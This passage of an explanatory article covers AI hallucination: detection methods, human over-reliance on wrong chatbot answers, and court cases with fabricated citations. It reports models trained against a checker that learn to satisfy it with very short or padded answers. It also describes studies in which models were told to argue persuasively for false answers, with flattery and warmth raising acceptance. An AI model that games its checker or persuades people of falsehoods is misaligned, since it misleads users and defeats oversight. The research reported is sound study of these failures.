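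The models don't seem to use the announced points to calculate whether to answer. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, so GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99.4 per cent confident. Its error rate among the questions it answered stayed at about 42 per cent. They then returned the penalty to 1 and raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40. No answer could earn that much, so the model should have declined every question. It became more cautious, and only 28.5 per cent of its answers were wrong, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. The points apparently work as a hint about how careful to be. The larger models in Kalai's open-rubric test did abstain more as penalties rose, but still not often enough.

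A prompt also adds no knowledge. When the researchers made the models answer every question, the share of wrong answers hardly depended on the prompt. Each question had one short answer, so the results may not apply to a long report with many claims.

### Asking several times and comparing

A model that invents a date will often invent a different one the next time. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measurement called semantic entropy, which works as follows:

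1. The software asks the model the same question several times, for example ten, with random sampling on.
2. Another model compares the answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1911" and "She finished it in 1911" form one group.
3. The software works out the share *p* of the answers in each group.
4. It computes the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is higher when the answers disagree more.

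Suppose the question is when an obscure architect finished a bridge. Four answers give 1911, three 1912, two 1909 and one 1921. The entropy is

*H* = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1)
= 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28 nats.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If all ten answers are 1911, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If all ten answers differ, it is ln 10, or 2.30. Grouping by meaning is essential because ten differently worded answers of 1911 would otherwise also score 2.30. Some versions, such as the one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting answers.

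A developer can withhold answers whose entropy is above a cutoff. The method needs no retraining, and it needs a list of correct answers only to choose a sensible cutoff. A user can do a rough version by hand by asking the same question in separate conversations and comparing the answers. The conversations should be separate because a model that sees its earlier answer may repeat it. The main drawback is the extra computation. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 further checks. *DRIFT* (2026) argues that a practical detector should use less computation than generating the answer.

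Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one sample to the next. If the model gives the same answer ten times, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured, on seven sets of questions, how often all the samples had the same meaning when the model hallucinated. The share ranged from 39 per cent on ambiguous trivia questions to 99 per cent on summaries of financial documents. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready for use as a safety gate in hospitals. That seems too optimistic for tasks like summarising, where a model may misread a passage the same way each time. Consistent answers don't rule out a planted falsehood either, because a model can repeat one every time.

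Newer detectors also use other signals, such as the probability of the words in the answer, which may be low even when all ten answers agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* found that, among questions whose samples all agreed, the typical hallucinated answer had less probable wording than the typical correct one on six of the seven sets. But depending on the set, 21 to 56 per cent of these hallucinations had more probable wording than the median correct answer.

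Other detectors read the model's internal activity. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes small programs, called probes, that estimate semantic entropy from this activity, avoiding most of the computation needed for repeated sampling. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program on the parts of a model that favour answering or abstaining. Its decisions to answer or abstain were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own, and it cut wrongful abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It also worked on kinds of questions that were not in its training data. These detectors take little computation to run, but building them requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have.

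Sampling several answers and keeping the most common one can reduce hallucinations, but training can weaken this effect. Wei and colleagues tested the method on a Llama model. Before any further training, taking more samples led to fewer hallucinations and more right answers. After training that rewarded only right answers, the model almost never declined to answer, and much of this benefit was gone.

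### Giving the model documents

If a fact appeared in the training text only once or not at all, the surest way to prevent a fabricated answer is to give the model the fact. Retrieval does this by searching for sources, and the answer often links to them. Searching takes time and computing power. In tests reported in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), models averaged between three and five searches per question.

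Wei and colleagues tested the same kinds of question with and without retrieved documents, which shows the effect of retrieval better than comparing two different tests. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Further training | Right: without → with documents | Wrong: without → with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7 billion) | None | 22.7% → 38.6% | 61.4% → 46.5% |
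| Qwen (7 billion) | Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 18.6% → 37.6% | 12.9% → 14.6% |
| Llama (8 billion) | None | 32.1% → 37.7% | 53.1% → 54.1% |
| Llama (8 billion) | Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 31.0% → 44.4% | 20.5% → 18.8% |

Documents increased the share of right answers in every row but reduced errors substantially in only one. Llama without further training made slightly more errors with documents, because it declined to answer less often. For the models that had learned to abstain, retrieval mostly turned abstentions into right answers. The two remedies therefore work well together, since retrieval supplies facts and the training discourages guesses when the search finds nothing useful.

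Stronger models do much better, but not perfectly. On the search questions in FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro declined 4 per cent, and about 12 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus declined 17 per cent and was also wrong in about 12 per cent of its answers, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.1. Cheng and colleagues chose hard questions, many of which require several steps. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Models should therefore do better on everyday searches. But Cheng and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change within five years, so we can learn little from the test about how models handle news. Newer versions of all these models have since come out.

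An error can survive retrieval in three ways. Suppose a user asks when a museum opened to the public.

- The source may be wrong. A travel blog gives 1934 instead of 1936, and the chatbot copies the mistake.
- The model may misread a good source. The museum's own page says that a collector founded it in 1932 and that it opened in 1936, and the chatbot answers 1932.
- The link may be real but irrelevant. The chatbot takes a date from its training, or makes one up, and links to the museum's home page, which doesn't mention the opening.

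Restricting the search to approved sources, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends for hospitals, helps with the first problem but not the other two. In FACTS, where models were told to use only a supplied document, the best of the 15, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74 per cent of the time.

Links that don't support the claim are harder to measure. The FACTS search test compares only the final answer with the correct one, so it would miss a useless link attached to a right answer. The European broadcasters' audit of news answers came closer to measuring this, because its journalists also judged the sourcing.

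To check a citation by hand, a reader opens the link, finds the passage, and compares it with the exact claim, including the date, the number and the person. The reader also considers whether the page is likely to be a reliable source for that claim. Someone who only confirms that the link works and that the page is about the right museum would miss all three errors.

Some automatic checks make the same mistake. They convert the answer and the source into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the texts are about similar things. But "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" are about the same thing, so the check can miss the contradiction. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that such a check separated true from false answers perfectly on one set of questions. On another, with hallucinations from ChatGPT, it flagged every faithful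 answer as false too. In that set, 87 per cent of the false answers were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences from the source. As models write more fluently, their errors stay closer to the subject, so this kind of check becomes less useful.

### Checking with a second model

A more careful automatic check uses another language model to compare the answer with the relevant documents and look for statements that the documents contradict or fail to support. Developers can run this check on finished answers or use it during training.

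In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters by checking its answers against web pages collected in advance. For each answer, software retrieved passages from these pages, and a checker model four times the size of the Qwen model looked for contradictions. An answer earned 1 point if the checker found none and 0 if it found any, so "I don't know" earned as much as a right answer. The researchers ran four copies of the checker during training.

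On PopQA, the trained model declined 55 per cent of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per cent, while its right answers fell only from about 20 to 18 per cent. When the researchers made it answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten anything. In short biographies, it left out most of the claims it had been making up. The average number of claims dropped from 30 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Its scores on mathematics, programming and following instructions stayed about the same on average.

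A model can learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more useful. When training did too little to keep the model close to its original version, it gave very short answers, which contain little for a checker to contradict. Chen and colleagues also tried a reward based on the percentage of claims that the documents supported. Models trained with it added irrelevant facts or made obvious, general statements, and their score on a helpfulness test fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward also misses false claims that the retrieved passages don't address, because nothing contradicts them and the answer still earns the point.

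The checker works much better with documents. In another run, a model without documents graded the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10. When the researchers corrected the factual error in one sample answer, its grade rose by only 0.1. Training with these grades increased the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. A developer who just asks a second model whether an answer is good may therefore make hallucination worse.

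Even a checker with reliable information makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues had a model check answers about images against a list of facts written by people. It found 78 per cent of the contradictions that people had marked, and people agreed with only 63 per cent of the contradictions it reported. Checking text against text may be easier, but with error rates like these, a person should look at the checker's reasons before rejecting an answer.

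### Errors that the model and its checker share

*HalluScan* (2026) notes that a judge model also tends to hallucinate. This matters most if it has learned the same falsehoods as the model it is checking. In an invented example, a chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a checker catches 80 per cent of errors. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's, 4 errors get through. But if 10 of the 20 errors are common misconceptions that both models learned from the same web pages, the checker misses all 10 of those and 2 of the other 10, so 12 errors get through.

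A checker is most likely to share the original error when a model checks its own answer, as when the prompt tells it to list the facts and verify each one. Self-checking can catch a slip, such as a miscalculation or a contradiction, but is unlikely to correct a date that the model learned wrongly. A checker from another company is somewhat safer, but it may share the error because developers train on much of the same public text. Giving the checker a reliable document helps more than switching to a different checker, because it can then compare the answer with the document instead of relying on memory.

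For some claims, checking a database works even better. A program can look up a software package in the public index, a court case in a legal database or a dissertation in a library catalogue. The lookup is fast and cheap, and the model's misconceptions can't affect the result because the program only compares the name with a list.

A database contains only what people have added, so an item missing from it may still exist, like the private software modules that Ravichander's group found. Finding an item proves even less, because a real court case may not support the lawyer's argument, and a reader has to open the judgment to find out.

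### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists which errors each remedy can fix and which remain. For example, checking a library catalogue won't help when a chatbot misreads a contract, and rewarding a model for abstaining won't supply the result of last week's election.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding "I don't know" in training | Training that makes guessing pay | Some right answers, and a risk that the model declines everything | Wrong answers the model is confident about |
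| Stating the cost of errors in the prompt | No instruction on how sure the model should be | Some right answers | Confident errors, and guesses by models that ignore the stakes |
| Asking several times | Arbitrary guesses about facts the model lacks | About ten times the computing | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Reading internal activity | Signs of uncertainty that don't affect the answer | Access to the model and labelled examples | Errors without such signs |
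| Retrieval | Missing or outdated facts | Searches and longer prompts | Bad sources and misread sources |
| Checking citations | Misread sources and links that don't support the claim | A reader's time | Mistakes in the source itself |
| A second model with documents | Unsupported claims in long answers | Another model, often a larger one | Claims the documents don't cover, and the checker's own mistakes |
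| Looking up a database | Invented names, titles, cases and references | A complete and current database | Real items that don't support the claim |

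## Why people accept false answers

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, asked Claude to summarise a paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. Illingworth knew this was false because he had written the paper. As Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, he and a colleague had run poetry workshops about environmental change with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems. They never studied memory, and the 27 per cent figure does not appear in their paper. The summary also gave the wrong year. If somebody else had written the paper, he writes, nothing in the summary would have alerted him to the errors.

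Most people ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes false answers harder to recognize. To find out how often they accept false answers, researchers give them chatbots set up to give wrong ones.

### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting its correct ones. In an invented example, Ada and Ben each ask a chatbot the same 100 questions, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

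| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 8 |
| All answers accepted, of 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Over-reliance | 16/20 = 80% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | 8/80 = 10% | 0/80 = 0% |

Ada and Ben agree with the chatbot equally often, but Ben is much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A researcher needs to measure both over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones) to see this difference. Somebody who rejects every answer has an over-reliance of zero but an under-reliance of 100 per cent.

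Some over-reliance can also be reasonable if it leads to fewer errors overall. If Ada could answer only half of 100 questions correctly by herself, she would make 50 errors alone but 20 by accepting every chatbot answer, even though her over-reliance would then be 100 per cent.

A survey that asks people how much they trust chatbots doesn't measure how often they accept wrong answers (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance). Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that trust is an attitude and reliance is an action. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Those who trusted chatbots more accepted more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. Higher trust therefore went with less under-reliance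 and more over-reliance, but the trust score alone doesn't show the rate of either.

Counting how often people agree with a chatbot's wrong answer also has a weakness, because they may have already believed it. Researchers can address this by asking people for an answer before and after the conversation, or by comparing their work with and without the chatbot.

### Advisers that were always wrong

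In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which people answered questions before and after input from an AI assistant. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Each participant first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. Every question had two options, and people in a preliminary test chose the right one only 47 per cent of the time.

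The participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. They had been warned that the adviser might not always be correct. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) with hidden instructions to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer. The last column below shows how many participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

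| Experiment | Participants | Shown the right answer after each conversation? | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Switched to the adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 21% | Helpful 95%, mixed 80%, unhelpful 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 23% | Helpful 90%, mixed 88%, unhelpful 89% |
| 3, conversations | 106 students | Yes | 95% | Helpful 67%, unhelpful 21% |
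| 3, conversations | 97 students | No | 95% | Helpful 38%, unhelpful 48% |
| 4, model as adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | Helpful 90%, mixed 55% |
| 4, person as adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 90% | Helpful 51%, mixed 45% |

Experiment 3 is the clearest test of over-reliance. Its fifth conversation was always about a question the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, 67 per cent followed the adviser that had been right four times and 21 per cent followed the one that had been wrong four times. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, a difference that is not statistically significant. People without feedback therefore did not noticeably lower their reliance on an adviser that had been wrong every time.

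Feedback also made people more likely to follow a helpful adviser when it was wrong. In Experiment 3, the helpful adviser made its first error in the fifth conversation, and 67 per cent of people who had seen proof of its earlier successes followed it, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. Illingworth has a similar concern about chatbots, which have almost stopped giving him nonexistent references in his own work. He worries that people stop looking for mistakes as mistakes become rarer.

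The high figures in Experiments 1 and 2 need some context. There the fifth question was one that the participant had been least sure about. Jones and colleagues estimate how often a person would switch by chance as

(1 − *c*)/2,

where *c* is the person's confidence. At 21 per cent confidence this is about 40 per cent, so an unhelpful adviser that won over 61 per cent of people did better than chance, but by less than the raw number suggests. In Experiment 3 the chance level was about 3 per cent. The 21 per cent who followed the unhelpful adviser there were too few, in a group of about 50, to rule out chance by the usual standard.

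Participants generally trusted the models from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until the adviser had proved itself. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, the model persuaded 83 per cent of the people it disagreed with, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. A good record could hardly raise that figure, so people mostly learned from feedback to trust a bad adviser less.

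In Experiment 4, people ended up with the model's answer 83 per cent of the time and with a human adviser's answer 65 per cent of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the beginning. This doesn't show that people prefer advice from machines, because the human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the subject and had to argue against their own original answer in 48 per cent of cases. Even when they argued for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", compared with 5 per cent for the model. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94 per cent of those who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI.

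None of these false answers was a hallucination, because the researchers had instructed the models to give them. The experiments therefore measure how readily people accept false answers, not how often chatbots produce them. The researchers had also told the models to persist when users objected, whereas a model that has hallucinated may back down. Even so, across the four experiments, the models gave in during 8 per cent of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood. Almost half of these concessions concerned one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days. The model had to argue that the starter reaches half its final size on day 5, although working backwards from day 10 easily shows that the answer is day 9.

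The participants also had to answer without looking anything up, and they earned nothing for being right. Both conditions probably made them easier to persuade.

### When people can look things up

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions and could consult any source they liked. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. It was right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

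Eighty-two participants checked the chatbot's answers to all six questions on websites that were not AI tools, while 63 never opened such a website. Whether people checked depended little on the question, and they were no more likely to check a false answer than an accurate one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere and tended to ask the same chatbot again when they wanted more information.

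Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with more correct answers. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources disagree. Wikipedia's list of countries, for instance, ranked Venezuela above Colombia for plants, so a reader who checked the chatbot's answer there could become more convinced of a falsehood. People who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The same person did no better on questions where they used more AI sources than usual.

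Liu and colleagues looked more closely at what people do while they work with a chatbot that gives them false information. They gave 77 participants, recruited from two universities, three kinds of task with a limit of 15 minutes for each:

- ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without
- summarising a scientific article of 700 words
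- planning a trip to Copenhagen.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4, and the researchers had instructed it to include plausible errors and defend them. For example, it recommended matches for the Moon, with a false explanation about oxygen. The article summary contained 11 false details, and the travel advice contained 20, including wrong admission prices and places that are not in Copenhagen. For these two tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking, they measured how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

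The software logged every click, scroll, keypress, copy and paste. It then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers compared the groups with people's over-reliance scores. In the trip task, people who kept many errors often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who kept few copied and pasted one to three times a minute and often edited the text afterwards. Careful readers also spent time on the task page before they turned to the chatbot. In the ranking task, some of the people who relied most on the chatbot went back to its answer for every item.

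Another, more surprising pattern covered only nine people. They paused, apparently because they doubted the answer, and then questioned the chatbot about it. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot defended its answer, and these people tended to accept it. One participant reported arguing with it until "it convinced me". Doubting the answer did not help much when they consulted no source other than the chatbot.

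These patterns are correlations, and some are based on very few people. People may copy quickly out of hurry or boredom as much as misplaced trust. The software also gave every moment of a task the same over-reliance score, so it couldn't show when a person accepted a particular error. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict over-reliance from behaviour.

### Fluency and detail

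Illingworth thinks "27%" was persuasive because an exact figure makes a sentence feel as though somebody has checked it. The summary also had the confident tone of an abstract. Fluent, specific writing by a person is often a sign of knowledge, since someone who has never read a paper would struggle to summarise it, but a language model can produce the same style without the facts.

Experiment 3 offers the best evidence that the text around an answer matters. Half of the participants saw only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is" followed by the option, instead of talking to the adviser. Of the participants, 17 per cent gave up their right answer after a hint, compared with 42 per cent after a conversation. If people deferred to anything labelled as AI, the hints should have worked about as well as the conversations. The comparison doesn't isolate fluency, though, because a conversation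 also supplies reasons and lets the adviser reply to objections.

Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage in such conversations only among people who were already confident, even though arguments for false answers contain mistakes that a listener could notice. They combined first and fifth conversations from all four experiments and estimated that, for people who were 50 per cent confident in their own answer, a model was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. At 90 per cent confidence, the truth had an advantage of 17 percentage points. But participants gave only about a fifth of their original answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those were wrong. People also mostly consult chatbots when they are unsure, which is when false arguments work best.

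People who are deliberately evaluating chatbots can also accept false answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how the answers looked and accepted false but well-written ones as credible. They also tended to confuse separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance.

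### Length and confident wording

People may find long answers more credible simply because they are long. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra text did not make it more accurate. In Experiment 4, the model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', with a median of 237 characters against 56. The model also used mathematics in 59 per cent of conversations, against 13 per cent for the advisers. This is consistent with length helping, but the model's arguments were also better informed. Sending more messages did not make anyone more persuasive, and in Experiment 2 longer exchanges tended to be slightly less successful, perhaps because people who disagreed kept talking.

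Confident wording probably has a similar effect, since a listener has little else to go by, and developers train chatbots in ways that encourage it. The experiments described here provide little direct evidence, however, because none compared confident and hesitant versions of the same answer. In the conversations that Jones's group analysed, appeals to authority were associated with less success, not more, but that link disappeared once the group took the adviser's other tactics into account.

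### Flattery, warmth and agreement

Jones and colleagues had another model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations from their experiments. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the adviser flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers allowed for how the participant had begun the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

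Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to a neutral chatbot and half to a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. It did not change how often they checked the answers, and only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's friendliness when they explained their decisions.

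The estimated effects on wrong and right answers are almost the same size, but the researchers emphasise the first because the second narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth probably makes people somewhat more agreeable in general. That would raise over-reliance and lower under-reliance, and it would explain why the warm chatbot had no clear effect on how many questions people got right.

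Illingworth warns that chatbots tend to agree with people who are wrong. When a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake, the user has no reason to check the answer. Earlier research cited by Yazan's group found that people are less likely to investigate a result that confirms what they already believe.

### The effort of checking

Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. At the faster rate, checking a report with 30 factual claims would take an hour. A study cited by Yazan's group found that 88 per cent of the messages in information-seeking conversations with chatbots contain a claim worth checking. People therefore have to choose what to check, but the participants who could look things up did not check false answers more often than true ones.

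Checking also takes up some of the time the chatbot was meant to save. Someone who gets a summary in five minutes may not want to spend another twenty comparing it with the article. Skipping the check can be sensible when little is at stake, but it becomes dangerous when the person does the same in work where an error would have serious consequences. The students planning an imaginary trip and those discussing sourdough had little to lose.

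### Missing feedback

In ordinary life, people seldom get the kind of feedback that participants received in Experiment 1. The effects of bad dietary advice may take years to appear, a failed job application could have many causes, and nobody may ever correct a false date in a family history. Chatbot users can therefore keep making the same misjudgement.

Participants without feedback could partly tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they accepted 81 per cent of true answers and 48 per cent of false ones. In Experiment 2, people rated the helpful adviser as wrong less often than the other two. Yet by the fifth conversation, participants without feedback followed a bad adviser as readily as a good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

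People could still follow an adviser after learning that it was bad. In Experiment 1, participants rated their willingness to follow the unhelpful adviser in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent had just followed its advice in the last conversation. A survey of their trust would have badly underestimated how much they relied on it.

Participants also could not tell why the chatbot was wrong. They rated "made errors" and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the second explanation was the true one. Someone who notices that a chatbot's answer is false may therefore mistake a falsehood planted by another person for a harmless error.

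### Distrust and resistance

Some people distrust machine advice too much. Research on simpler decision software has found both "algorithm aversion", in which people trust a program less than its record deserves, and "algorithm appreciation", in which they trust it too much. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 31 participants wrote that they distrusted chatbots by default, and 19 wrote that they trusted them. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer. This helped them avoid some false answers but also led them to reject some true ones, and overall they got slightly fewer questions right. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people rejected a model's predictions even though the model was substantially more accurate than they were and its predictions came with explanations.

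Many people resist false answers. In the conversations of Experiment 3, 58 per cent kept their right answer when a fluent adviser argued hard for the wrong one. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat better at resisting. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this trait, a fairly large difference, lowered the adviser's success by about 4 percentage points. In the study with web access, people familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" more often found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. They did not check more than others, so they may have judged what they read more critically.

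Feeling knowledgeable protects people much less. Jones and colleagues asked people to rate their expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher answered more of the original questions correctly, but they were no harder to talk out of a right answer. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's false answer about it. Illingworth caught his "27%" because he knew exactly what was in the paper, and general knowledge of poetry or climate research might not have been enough.

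## What helps users catch false answers

A lawyer who gets the name of a court decision from a chatbot can check within minutes that it exists by looking it up in a legal database. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, didn't do this. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI errors, they had limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

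Nobody looked for the cases before filing, and after the first warning the lawyers relied on text from the same program that had produced the fake cases. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), he wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that court rules require lawyers to ensure their filings are accurate.

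A draft that a chatbot has corrected needs to be checked again. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case from that year in which a law clerk found made-up quotations in the first draft of a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

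The consulting firm Deloitte had similar trouble with a 2025 report for the Australian government. Because of errors in the report, it repaid the final instalment of the A$440,000 contract, which was A$97,587.11 including tax. These figures come from *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that Claude wrote and Hetzscholdt published, so they should be checked too. The repayment implies that the government had already paid, so the errors had probably got past reviewers on both sides, but it doesn't show which reviewers failed to open the references.

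### What the number of court cases shows

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. The table combines figures from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), Charlotin's page and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
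|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total can only rise, so it doesn't show whether the problem is still getting worse. New entries may also concern older decisions. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Recent quarters may look low because decisions take time to reach a database. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate Canadian count was still rising, from 104 decisions in 2025 to 146 between January and late September 2026.

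Better detection could explain part of the growth. eDiscovery Today doubts this, arguing that better detection would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That objection is weak because judges mostly read the filings in front of them and have little reason to search closed cases for invented citations.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated content, plus a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. It leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings involved a chatbot, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate. Many entries also don't involve a punished lawyer. Of the 1,492 US entries in October 2026, 885 concerned people representing themselves. Vaquill counted 587 entries involving lawyers, and the database marks 116 of those as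 having led to a professional sanction.

To measure how often a model hallucinates citations, researchers have to check all the citations it gives. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test that gave about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free models. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 citations and found that GPT-5.1 had hallucinated 6.57 per cent of the ones it gave. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation. Newer models also cited more cases, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

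Lawyers can't avoid the problem just by buying a specialised tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that use retrieval. That test differed from Princeton's, so the figures don't show that specialised tools are worse than ChatGPT.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53 per cent, false descriptions of real cases 26 per cent and false quotations 20 per cent. A user who checked only that each case exists would miss nearly half of these errors. The real share missed may be higher, because a court can spot a missing case more easily than a misdescribed one.

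### Doubting the right answers

Courts can punish lawyers for not checking a chatbot's answers. To help other users catch false answers, developers and researchers have tried confidence labels, links, warnings and other aids. These aids are most useful if they make people doubt false answers but not true ones.

A warning that makes users doubt every answer can lead them to reject more right answers than wrong ones. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a user 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and she accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. If a warning made her a quarter less likely to accept any answer, she would accept 54 right and 9 wrong, avoiding 3 errors but losing 18 right answers. An aid that helped her find the weak answers might leave her with 70 right and 4 wrong. Both reduce over-reliance, so the warning would look successful in a study that measured only the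 acceptance of wrong answers. General doubt is still useful if it leads her to check answers rather than simply reject them.

### A large test of confidence labels and sources

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several aids on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Most of the researchers worked at Meta at the time. Each participant had to spend at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one question to a chatbot and its answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

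Some participants saw only the answer. The others also saw one of five indicators:

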